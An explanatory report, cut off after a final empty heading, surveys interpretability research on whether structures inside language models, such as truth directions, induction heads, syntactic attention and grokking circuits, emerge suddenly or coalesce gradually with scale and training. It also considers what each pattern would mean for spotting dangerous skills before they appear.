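# Do internal representations in large language models emerge suddenly or coalesce gradually?

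## Internal representations, scale, and the two descriptions

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in a text. Engineers choose its architecture and the training procedure that adjusts its parameters, but they do not specify what those parameters should encode. Researchers nevertheless find organised structure inside trained models, such as patterns that track the position of pieces on a game board or whether a sentence is true. On one account, as models get larger and train for longer, this structure appears abruptly once a model passes some threshold. On another, it builds up from weaker pieces that were there all along.

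### What researchers find inside a model

Take the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada." The model splits it into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then modifies these vectors. The vector at a given layer and token is an activation. In the transformer, the architecture behind today's main language models, each layer adds to the vector it receives:

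activation after layer ℓ = activation after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the activation at any layer as the starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In *Pythia*, a family of open research models, its width ranges from 512 numbers in the smallest model to 5,120 in the largest (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023).

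To find where a model represents the truth of the Chicago sentence, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, on that sentence and on a matching true sentence about Toronto. They copied activations one at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far each copy shifted the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE. Activations over the city's name shifted the answer, as one would expect, and so did those at the end of the input, where the model produces its answer. Activations over the statement's last word and its full stop also shifted it, and Marks and Tegmark took these to hold the statement's truth value.

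A feature is a single property that a model represents, and the usual working assumption is that it corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. An activation is then a sum, with so much of a "true statement" direction, so much of "about a city", and so on. One simple way to find the direction for truth is to average the activations of many true statements, average those of many false ones, and subtract:

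θ = mean(true) − mean(false)

For a new activation h, the product θ·h should be high if the statement is true and low if it is false. θ is therefore a probe, a simple classifier that recovers a property from activations. Other probes fit the direction by logistic regression.

A probe trained to detect truth may instead detect likelihood, because true sentences are often also likely ones. To check for this, Marks and Tegmark trained a comparison probe on probable and improbable text. It did worse than chance on some sets of statements, especially where the true version tends to be the improbable one. Their truth probes generalized better across topics. Those trained on comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy in the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models. High accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the direction the probe found. Researchers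 test that by adding the direction to the activations and observing the output, a method called steering that a later section covers.

The single truth direction used as an example here is also a simplification. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) starts from a finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that probes fitted to affirmative statements fail on negated ones, because truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace with a separate direction for polarity. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts and break down when a statement's truth depends on intermediate results that the model must compute.

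A space of a few thousand dimensions may hold far more than a few thousand features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored extra features along directions that were no longer at right angles. Each active feature then looks like a slight activation of its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active at the same time, and the network's nonlinearity filters out much of the small noise. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but in large language models it remains a hypothesis,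 as Barez and colleagues stress.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo superposition. Such a network rewrites an activation h as Dz, where the columns of D form a large learned dictionary of directions and z lists how strongly each one is present. Training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many dictionary entries at once. Unlike a probe, which needs labelled examples of true and false statements, a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. Researchers must therefore work out afterwards what each entry represents, and entries can duplicate or absorb one another.

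Probes and dictionaries describe what is in the activations. To explain how it gets there, researchers look for a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) identifies a circuit for encoding truth in a one-layer toy transformer. The model is trained on pairs of statements, such as France–Paris followed by Churchill–British. In each pair, either both statements are correct or both have their attributes replaced with random ones, so a model that can tell whether the first is correct will predict the second better.

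In the toy model, the subject "France" adds the memorised answer "Paris" to the residual stream with strength β₁ and subtracts itself with strength α₁. The attribute that actually follows subtracts itself (β₂) and adds the subject it belongs to (α₂). These contributions largely cancel when the statement is true, so the squared length of the summed vector is larger by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ when it is false. A normalisation step then divides each activation by its length, which makes the component shared by true and false statements larger for the true ones and so creates a linear truth signal. Ravfogel and colleagues offer this as one possible mechanism, but found no evidence that normalisation plays this role in a real 6.9-billion-parameter model.

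### What "scale" can mean

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), the most-cited paper on sudden jumps in ability, lists three kinds of scale: the number of parameters, the size of the training dataset and the amount of computation. Researchers who save checkpoints (copies of a model partway through training) also study training steps within one run. These quantities tend to rise together because developers usually give bigger models more computation.

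The Pythia models help separate the effects of model size and training time. Biderman and colleagues trained models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters on the same data in the same order, and saved 154 checkpoints of each. Each step processes about 2.1 million tokens, so a full run of 143,000 steps covers about 300 billion. Researchers can compare checkpoints of a single model, or models of different sizes at the same step.

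The two comparisons can give different results. Biderman and colleagues found that after step 65,000, accuracy on a task began to correlate with how often the task's terms occur in the training data. This happened in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, but the correlation was largely absent from smaller ones. Tracking only the 410-million-parameter model throughout training would have revealed little or no correlation.

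Such disagreements have mechanical causes. Within one run, steps, data and compute increase together while the learning rate follows a preset schedule, so checkpoint 10,000 of a long run differs from the final model of a 10,000-step run. Models of different sizes have activation spaces of different widths, and a direction in one model has no automatic counterpart in another. Directions also drift within a run, and Barez and colleagues note that a probe trained on one checkpoint performs worse on another. Researchers therefore usually have to train a new probe for each checkpoint or model and compare the scores.

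The make-up of the data also matters. In the synthetic experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues, raising the share of true examples delayed the truth signal, so the threshold in training steps depended partly on the dataset. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) reports sudden learning as training data increase, in transformers that learned a formal language, but this is not evidence about the effect of adding parameters. The choice of variable can even determine whether there is a transition. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) discusses a definition of emergence with a sharp transition in the ratio of texts to skills, and distinguishes this from a transition in model size.

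### The two descriptions

The word "emergence" has several meanings in this debate. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* applies it to an ability that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that this wording leaves out suddenness, although suddenness was plainly intended. In the older sense from the study of complex systems, where the whole is hard to predict from its parts, everything a neural network learns is emergent. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) finds that researchers use the word both for sudden jumps in accuracy and for capacities that nobody explicitly trained. A section below covers a further view, that emergence means a new and simpler level of description becomes available.

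This report instead uses two narrower terms. Sudden emergence means that a structure is absent below some scale or training step and forms within a narrow range above it. Coalescence means that a structure forms as parts already present in weaker form continuously strengthen, align or merge. This is a working distinction, and researchers more often write "phase transition" for the first and "gradual" or "smooth" for the second. Both terms describe the model's internal structure rather than its behaviour, since an ability can improve suddenly while the mechanism behind it grows slowly.

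If a structure that supports a dangerous skill coalesces gradually, developers have something to watch for and can intervene before the skill works. If it emerges suddenly, the last checkpoint before the change may look harmless, and CSET warns that such jumps could leave too little time for safeguards. But gradual change is a useful warning only to someone who knows what to look for. Barez and colleagues find that in nearly all demonstrations of internal early warning, researchers studied the finished mechanism first, then traced it back through saved checkpoints.

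### Four tests

Let *m* be a number that researchers compute from a model's internals, and let *s* be any measure of scale. The dispute is about the shape of the curve *m*(*s*). For the running example, Ravfogel and colleagues measured such a curve across successive checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. At each checkpoint, they gave the model groups of four statements and fitted a probe to tell whether the context before the last statement was true or false. They scored the probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also recorded how often the model completed the final fact correctly.

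| Training step | Truth probe (AUC) | Facts completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.383 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.467 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.587 | 24.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.648 | 43.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.667 | 54.7% |
| 20,000 | 0.754 | 65.5% |
| 40,000 | 0.759 | 72.7% |
| 60,000 | 0.802 | 77.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.818 | 83.5% |
| 143,000 | 0.831 | 87.5% |

Gradual coalescence predicts a measurable precursor below the threshold, and sudden emergence does not. Whether the table shows one depends on how noisy the scores are. The untrained network scores 0.383, which is further from chance (0.5) than the 0.587 at step 3,000, so that early rise could be noise. Step 5,000 is the first point at which the score is further from chance than it was before training, and the difference is small. A partial signal then persists for tens of thousands of steps, which favours coalescence, but the table can't establish whether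 there is a real signal any earlier.

The width of a change on a log axis is log₁₀(s₉₀/s₁₀), in powers of ten, where s₁₀ and s₉₀ are the scales at which *m* has completed 10% and 90% of its rise. Calculating the width is safer than judging a plot by eye, because steady growth looks like a late surge when the horizontal axis is logarithmic. A quantity that rises in a straight line from zero and then stops has a width of log₁₀ 9, or about 0.95, so a sudden change should have a width well below that. Counting the rise from 0.5 to 0.83 and interpolating between rows, the Pythia curve reaches its 10% point at roughly step 2,100 and its 90% point at roughly step 58,000. Its width is therefore about 1.4, which is gradual. But when Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small one-layer transformer on synthetic facts, it memorised them within 1,000 batches, and the truth signal then appeared abruptly at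 around 7,500.

Comparing models of different sizes can't locate a transition more precisely than the gaps between those sizes. Marks and Tegmark studied how three sizes of LLaMA-2 represent "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. At 7 billion parameters, the activations clustered by surface details such as the word "eighty". At 13 billion, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison. At 70 billion, they separated along a common direction. The 13-billion results seem to show that the separate representations exist before they align. But the largest model has more than five times as many parameters as the middle one, so the directions could have aligned either gradually or suddenly between those sizes.

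The toy circuit has four strengths, α₁, α₂, β₁ and β₂, which form at different times. Ravfogel and colleagues observed that the memorised answer (β₁) formed first, then the two self-subtractions (α₁ and β₂), and finally the link from attribute back to subject (α₂). The truth signal depends on the products α₁α₂ and β₁β₂, so the early growth of β₁ adds nothing to it until β₂ forms. Tracking only the final signal would miss that early growth.

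A jump in one training run may be an accident of its random seed, which fixes the model's starting parameters and the order of its data. Averaging over runs can hide jumps, because jumps at scattered steps average out to a smooth slope. The abrupt signal in the small transformer is an average over five seeds, so those five jumps must have come close together. For real language models, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Probe scores for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and sentiment, began to improve around step 1,000 and rose quickly until about step 10,000, with similar trajectories across seeds and sizes. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers in final accuracy, both at 410 million parameters and both with spikes in the training loss. Truth was not among the seven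 properties, and the Pythia-6.9B truth curve comes from a single run.

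## The case for sudden emergence

The argument that structure forms suddenly started with observations of models' behaviour. The standard example is three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The model with 6 billion parameters answered correctly about 1% of the time, the 13-billion model about 8%, and the 175-billion model about 80%. Anyone who had seen only the smaller models' results would have expected accuracy to stay near zero. These models are several generations old and no longer show what language models can do, but the example is still useful for studying how an ability arrived.

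*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* collected dozens of such cases. Its idea of emergence, that quantitative changes in a system can produce qualitative changes in its behaviour, comes from *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. A language model's accuracy stays close to chance until the model reaches a critical scale, then rises well above chance, a pattern the survey likens to a phase transition. The critical scale varies between model families. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3's accuracy jumped at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion and about five times the training computation. The survey notes that better data could also lower the threshold.

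The best example of sudden emergence may be Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers thought the architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google then scaled PaLM, a model without that change, from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, and performance jumped above chance, so the obstacle had been scale rather than design.

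The survey suggests one possible reason for a threshold. A task with *l* sequential steps may need a network with at least on the order of *l* layers, in which case a shallower network would fail outright. The survey also acknowledges that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a jump, an objection examined in a later section.

Accuracy scores can't establish what happened inside these models. But if the jump is real, the sudden view predicts that an internal structure should form within a narrow range, without a precursor, and before the ability appears. Delaying or blocking the structure should also delay or block the ability. Researchers have tested these predictions most thoroughly on a small circuit that copies patterns.

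### How an induction head completes a pattern

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C and later A B again. The likely next token is C, and a transformer can work this out with two attention heads in different layers. An attention head is one of several units that work independently within an attention layer. At the current position the head computes a vector called a query, and at each available position a vector called a key. It then takes most of its information from the positions whose keys best match the query. The completion takes three steps:

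1. A head in an earlier layer attends from every token to the token just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position of C now also carries the information that B came before it.
2. At the second B, a head in a later layer forms its query from the current token, B. Its keys contain what the earlier head wrote, so the best match is the position whose predecessor was B. That is the position of C.
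3. The later head copies the identity of C into the output, which raises the probability that the model predicts C.

The later head is the induction head. In its simplest form, it matches only on B. If B has occurred several times with different successors, matching on A as well picks out the right successor. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports often finding heads that match on several preceding tokens.

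In a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their results, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked this account in two-layer models. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss remained. For the earlier head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, a simple rule based on matching B recovered about 65%, and adding matches on A B recovered another 10%. The three steps therefore explain about three quarters of the induction head's contribution.

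The rule works for any A, B and C, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by running models on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where no memorised phrase can help.

This circuit needs both halves to complete the pattern. An attention score depends on the vectors at the two positions it connects, so a head can't use information about what preceded a token unless an earlier head has written it there. An ordinary one-layer transformer therefore can't form an induction head. This makes the circuit a good candidate for sudden emergence, although its parts might grow gradually, as a later section discusses.

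### A narrow window in training

Olsson and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They wanted to know how much a model benefits from the text it has already read, which they call in-context learning. Their measure compares two positions in the text, averaged over many examples:

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

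The loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A model that uses context well has a lower loss at token 500, so its score, the loss at token 500 minus the loss at token 50, is more negative. Early in training, the gap between the two losses was less than 0.15 nats (units of natural logarithm). It then grew to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. The probability given to the correct token was therefore typically at most 1.16 times as high at token 500 as at token 50 early in training, and about 1.5 times as high later.

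In the large models, the change took place between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, which is the first 1–2% of training. In the small models, it took place between about 1 and 3 billion tokens. If these windows run from 10% to 90% of the rise, they are about 0.3 and 0.5 powers of ten wide. Both are well below the 0.95 of a straight ramp, so the change is sudden by this test.

Induction heads formed in the same window. Olsson and colleagues scored every head by the share of its attention that went to the token an induction head should pick, a continuous measure with no threshold. The training loss also showed a small bump, where it fell more steeply than just before or after. This was the only place where the loss curve was not convex. The loss averages over every kind of prediction and would barely change if the model learned an ability such as arithmetic, so even a small bump implies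 a widespread change.

The models' mistakes changed too. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A circuit that copies earlier patterns would produce that error, but a general improvement in language modelling would not.

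All this could still be coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make the circuit easier to build. In their "smeared key" models, each head can blend the key at position *j* with the key at the position before it:

new kⱼ = σ(α)·kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))·kⱼ₋₁

Here α is a number that the head learns, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. Each key can now include information about the preceding token, so the model no longer needs the earlier head in step 1. With this change, one-layer models, which otherwise never improve much at in-context learning, went through the jump. Two-layer models went through it earlier than they did without the change.

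This is the best evidence that the jump depends on the circuit. The smeared-key models and their controls followed the same training schedule and differed only in architecture, so the schedule does not explain the difference between them. Without this comparison, the schedule might have seemed to cause the jump, because the learning rate in the small models was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which is inside their window of change.

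Removing heads from trained models gave a similar result. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, and Olsson and colleagues did not run the test on their largest models, but they found that some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model do more than repeat phrases. One of them passes the random-token test, but when the model reads a sentence followed by its translation, the head attends to the word in the original sentence whose translation should come next. If such heads are common, the formation of a narrow circuit could give a model a fairly broad ability.

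It is less certain how sharp the change is in large models. Olsson and colleagues had about 15 snapshots of each, taken at successive doublings of the number of training steps, so a window that spans one doubling contains one or two snapshots. They saved the small models, which have at most six layers, about every 50 million tokens, so the window contains about 40 snapshots.

Olsson and colleagues also raise the possibility that models learn at this point to combine layers in general, and that induction heads are only one result. That would weaken the claim that induction heads explain in-context learning, but not the case for sudden emergence, because learning to combine layers would itself be an abrupt internal change.

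### Syntactic structure before grammatical ability

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found a similar jump in BERT, a masked language model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in particular grammatical relations, such as those between adjectives and the nouns they modify or between verbs and their objects. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they chose the best head for each relation and counted how often its strongest link pointed to the right word.

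They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs. For instance, a model should assign a higher probability to "These patients do respect themselves" than to the same sentence ending in "himself". Random guessing would score 0.5.

In all three of their training runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Syntactic attention shot up at the start of this fall and then levelled off. The loss kept dropping, and only then did grammatical accuracy turn sharply upwards. The internal structure came before the ability, as the sudden view predicts. To date the two jumps, Chen and colleagues looked for the point *t* at which a curve *f* accelerates most:

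break(f, Δ) = the *t* that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

This formula returns a point for any curve, even a smooth one, so it can date a jump but can't show that one occurred. The evidence for abruptness is the shape of the curves. Both jumps remained when Chen and colleagues replaced the accuracy scores with continuous ones, and when they plotted the curves against the distance the parameters had moved instead of the number of training steps. A measure of the representations' complexity also changed direction, falling for most of training but rising between the two jumps.

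Chen and colleagues then interfered with the structure while it was forming. They added a term to the training loss:

L = (ordinary loss) + λ · Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically connected words, and γ is the strongest attention between the two words in any head. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention, and a negative λ rewards it.

| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 steps |
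|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training removed any clear jump in either measure and left the models worse at grammar. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability, which is a little strong. The suppressed models still scored 0.67 and 0.62, well above guessing, so they learned some grammar in another way, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

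Promoting syntactic attention did little to improve grammatical accuracy and made the loss much worse. Across 25 separately trained BERT models, those with more syntactic attention were also no better at grammar. These results fit a threshold better than a simple gradual account in which a stronger structure gives a stronger ability. In the promoted models, grammatical accuracy began to jump before syntactic attention had finished rising, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the structure need only reach a certain level.

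The timing of the suppression also mattered. Suppressing syntactic attention for only 3,000 steps made the spike that followed come sooner and rise higher, though the small gain in model quality was no longer significant at 300,000 steps. With longer suppression, models switched at around step 6,000 to a different strategy that apparently relied on more distant context. The syntactic spike then weakened and eventually disappeared. Models did worst when Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty during this switch. They interpret these results as competition between two solutions, in which a model that has gone through one transition can no longer go through the other.

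They caution that the penalty may have acted on something closely related to syntactic attention rather than syntactic attention itself. This matters little here, since that would also be an internal structure. More seriously, they caution that abrupt jumps might vanish with a better architecture and better optimiser settings. The suddenness would then come from a particular way of training the model rather than from learning grammar.

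### Word formation in a very small model

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a transition in a far smaller network, a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They trained it to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds and up to 600 epochs. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters of text and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text.

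The average length of correct words grew from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters along an S-shaped curve. The variety of incorrect words peaked near epoch 250 and then collapsed. Early on the model often produced "y", then briefly "yo", and then "you", whose count rose sharply as the other two fell, but the loss showed nothing comparable to any of these changes.

Hong and Hong place the transition at epochs 230–250, largely on the basis of two statistics. They divided the generated text into 21-word windows, counted the correct words in each, and computed the index of dispersion, D = variance / mean. A Poisson distribution, which describes independent random events, has D = 1. For correct words, D fell from near 1 to below it, while for incorrect words it rose from below 1 towards 1. They interpret this reversal as a change from scattered successes to regular, structured usage. The second statistic,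 the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the whole distribution of counts differs from a Poisson distribution, and it changed sharply in the same epochs.

The reversal has a simpler explanation. If each word in a 21-word window is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the number of correct words has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p), so D = 1 − p. For incorrect words, D = p. As the model improves and *p* rises, D for correct words falls from near 1 and D for incorrect words rises towards 1, which is the reported pattern. This can happen without any new regularity in the order of the words. D may therefore largely reflect the share of correct words, in which case its agreement with the other measures is weaker confirmation than it seems.

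The study measures only generated text, not activations, so it can't show that an internal structure formed suddenly. Its main distinction is also all-or-nothing, since "yo" counts as an error and "you" as a success. Some of the change was fairly slow, with growth in the number of different correct words accelerating from epoch 250 to epoch 400, a quarter of the run. The study does show that a tiny model's output can reorganise while its loss falls smoothly.

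### From training time to model size

The original claim was about bigger models, but most of the internal evidence comes from following small models through training. If the mechanism that the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 uses for addition emerged suddenly with scale, the 6-billion-parameter model should contain no weak version of it. The accuracy figures can't test this, because a model could score about 1% with either a weak mechanism or none.

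Induction heads aren't evidence of a threshold in parameter count either. After the jump, the in-context learning score was nearly the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models were better at predicting every token, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. The only size threshold was between one layer and two, and the smeared-key change removed it without adding a layer. A later section covers features that sparse autoencoders find only in larger models, which are more direct evidence about size.

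Defenders of the sudden view can connect jumps between model sizes with jumps during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes research in which a model's training loss predicts its abilities better than its number of parameters does. On this account, performance on a task stays at chance until the loss falls to a certain level. A small model may never reach that level, while a larger one reaches it partway through training. The two jumps would then be the same event. To test this, researchers would have to look for the same circuit in models of several sizes, at checkpoints where their losses match.

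## The case for gradual coalescence

A model's behaviour can jump long after the mechanism behind the new behaviour has started to form. On the gradual view, the mechanism builds up over many training steps, and accuracy improves only once the mechanism outweighs whatever the model did before. The best evidence comes from a small transformer that learned to add. Researchers worked out its algorithm almost completely and could then trace how it developed during training.

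### A circuit that grows while accuracy stays flat

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 100 + 30 gives 17. They trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The model soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

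The trained model adds by rotation:

1. It converts each number *n* into the sine and cosine of an angle, *wn*, where w = 2πk/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. This model relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the angles of *a* and *b* with identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each candidate answer *c*, the model computes cos(w(a + b − c)) at all five frequencies and adds up the results. The candidate with the highest total wins.

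For 100 + 30, the correct answer, 17, gives a + b − c = 113. That is a whole number of turns at every frequency, so all five cosines equal 1. The candidate 18 is only one away, but its cosines are about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. If the five frequencies have equal weight, 17 scores 5 and 18 scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the model's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything else cut it by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise.

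They then used these deletions to define two progress measures, continuous quantities that track a mechanism as it forms. *Restricted loss* is the model's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output, and it falls as the rotation circuit becomes able to solve the task alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when only those frequencies are removed. It stays low while the model relies on memorised answers and rises as the model comes to depend on the circuit.

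| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, training loss and test loss are both flat, so neither curve shows the circuit developing. Nanda and colleagues attribute this development to weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The rotation circuit solves the task with smaller parameters than memorisation needs, so the penalty keeps pushing the model towards it even after the training loss has almost reached zero. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, their models did not grok.

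According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up study of similar tasks, accuracy doesn't improve at first as the general circuit grows because the memorised solution adds noise that swamps it. The memorised solution is useless on test pairs but still affects the output. Accuracy jumps when the general circuit becomes strong enough to overcome this noise.

Circuit formation starts at epoch 1,400 and cleanup ends at epoch 14,000. The whole change therefore spans one power of ten, about as wide as a straight ramp, while cleanup alone spans less than 0.2 powers of ten. The comparison is rough because these widths are measured between phase boundaries rather than between 10% and 90% points. The internal change isn't perfectly even. Restricted loss bends where grokking begins, and the model's weights concentrate on a few frequencies most sharply during cleanup. So the circuit clearly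 has a long precursor, but some of the internal reorganisation is fast too.

### How two inputs merge

In modular addition, coalescence means that a circuit gets stronger. It can also mean, more literally, that the representations of different inputs move together until they are the same. *When Representations Align* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2024) offers a theory of when this happens.

The theory splits a network at a hidden layer. The part before that layer, the encoder, maps each input to a representation, and the part after it, the decoder, maps the representation to an output. Suppose two inputs have the same target and the network gets only the first right. Training can correct the second by changing the decoder's output for its representation. It can also change the encoder to move that representation towards the first input's, because a continuous decoder gives similar outputs for nearby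 representations. Gradient descent makes both changes at once, and the starting point determines which one ends up correcting the error.

Take two inputs whose target is 1. Let *d* be the distance between their representations and *s* the slope of the decoder between them, so that their predictions differ by *s* × *d*. The targets are equal, so training has to bring this difference to zero by closing the gap or flattening the slope. With equal learning rates and suitable units, gradient descent changes the two quantities as follows:

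rate of change of d = −s²d

rate of change of s = −d²s

The quantity d² − s² therefore stays constant throughout training, and it determines whether the gap d or the slope s falls to zero. Suppose the representations start close together, with d = 0.1 and s = 0.5, so the network predicts 1 for one input and 0.95 for the other. Then d² − s² = −0.24, and the slope can't reach zero because d² would have to be negative. Instead, the gap closes, which merges the two representations, and the slope settles at about 0.49.

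Now suppose the representations start far apart, with *d* = 2 and the same slope, so the predictions are 1 and 0. Then *d*² − *s*² = 3.75, so this time the gap can't close. The slope falls to zero while *d* settles at about 1.94. The network gives the right answer for both inputs but has learned them separately.

For any two inputs, including those with different targets, van Rossem and Saxe derive the final gap:

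final d² = P/2 + √(P²/4 + Q²)

*P* depends on the starting gap and slope, and equals d² − s² in the example above. *Q* is proportional to the distance between the inputs multiplied by the distance between their targets. If the targets are equal, *Q* is zero and the inputs merge whenever *P* is negative, but if the targets differ, *Q* keeps the representations apart. Small initial weights put all the representations close together at the start, so their final arrangement reflects the task, whereas with large initial weights it mostly reflects the random starting point.

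A simple test is the XOR task, in which a network receives two bits and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The inputs (0,0) and (1,1) share a target even though they are as far apart as two inputs can be. In a 20-layer network with small initial weights, the representations of both same-target pairs merged, and with large initial weights neither pair's did. In a two-layer network with small initial weights, only one pair's merged. The theory did not predict this, because it assumes a network flexible enough to behave like any smooth function.

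The theory also describes only two inputs at a time. On images of handwritten digits, the predicted distances between representations correlated with the measured distances at 0.70, but van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend the theory to larger datasets. Language models train on an enormous number of inputs, so the theory provides a possible mechanism for merging in these models but no direct evidence that merging occurs.

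### Mergers that end in a jump

Gradual merging can still produce a sudden gain in ability. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025), a recurrent network reads a string of zeros and ones one digit at a time, updating a hidden state as it goes, and has to report whether the number of ones so far is odd. The network trained only on strings of up to ten digits, yet it eventually gave correct answers for strings of up to 10,000.

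Van Rossem and Saxe mapped the network's states at each epoch. Each state is the hidden activation after some string, and arrows show which state the next digit leads to. At first, the map had only a few states, with random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree in which every training string had its own state, which amounts to memorising the answers. When the training loss reached zero, states began to merge.

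The network can merge its states for the strings 11 and 0 without losing accuracy, because both strings contain an even number of ones and the right answer will be the same for both whatever digits follow. The states for 1 and 0 must stay separate because those strings need different answers. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every possible future output.

These mergers also explain the jump. In the tree, an eleventh digit leads to a state that training has never shaped, so the network's answer is arbitrary. Each merger redirects some arrows to states that already exist. Once every arrow leads to an existing state, the map covers strings of any length, and the error falls for all lengths at once. Until then, mergers accumulate without improving the answers on long strings. A later section gives equations for smooth change that looks sudden.

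The amount of training data also had a threshold. Van Rossem and Saxe trained many networks with different amounts of data and different initial weights, then tested each on strings of 100 digits. Accuracy jumped from 0.5, the level expected from guessing, to 1.0 once there was enough data and the initial weights were small enough. All the networks had fitted their training data, so training performance did not show which ones would generalise.

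Many pairs of representations that later merged first moved apart. The theory reproduces this initial divergence if one representation changes faster than the other, and van Rossem and Saxe suggest that the divergence may explain why the network builds a tree before simplifying it. The divergence also makes precursors harder to recognise, because someone who measured the distance between two such representations early in training would see it growing and might conclude that they were separating permanently.

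The result held for other tasks that a finite set of states can solve, but only partly for transformers. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction, van Rossem and Saxe found a similar pattern of splitting and merging in the attention weights but no clear sign of it in the hidden representations. A transformer has no single hidden state that it updates after each symbol, so merged states can't form a loop in the same way.

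### Features through pre-training

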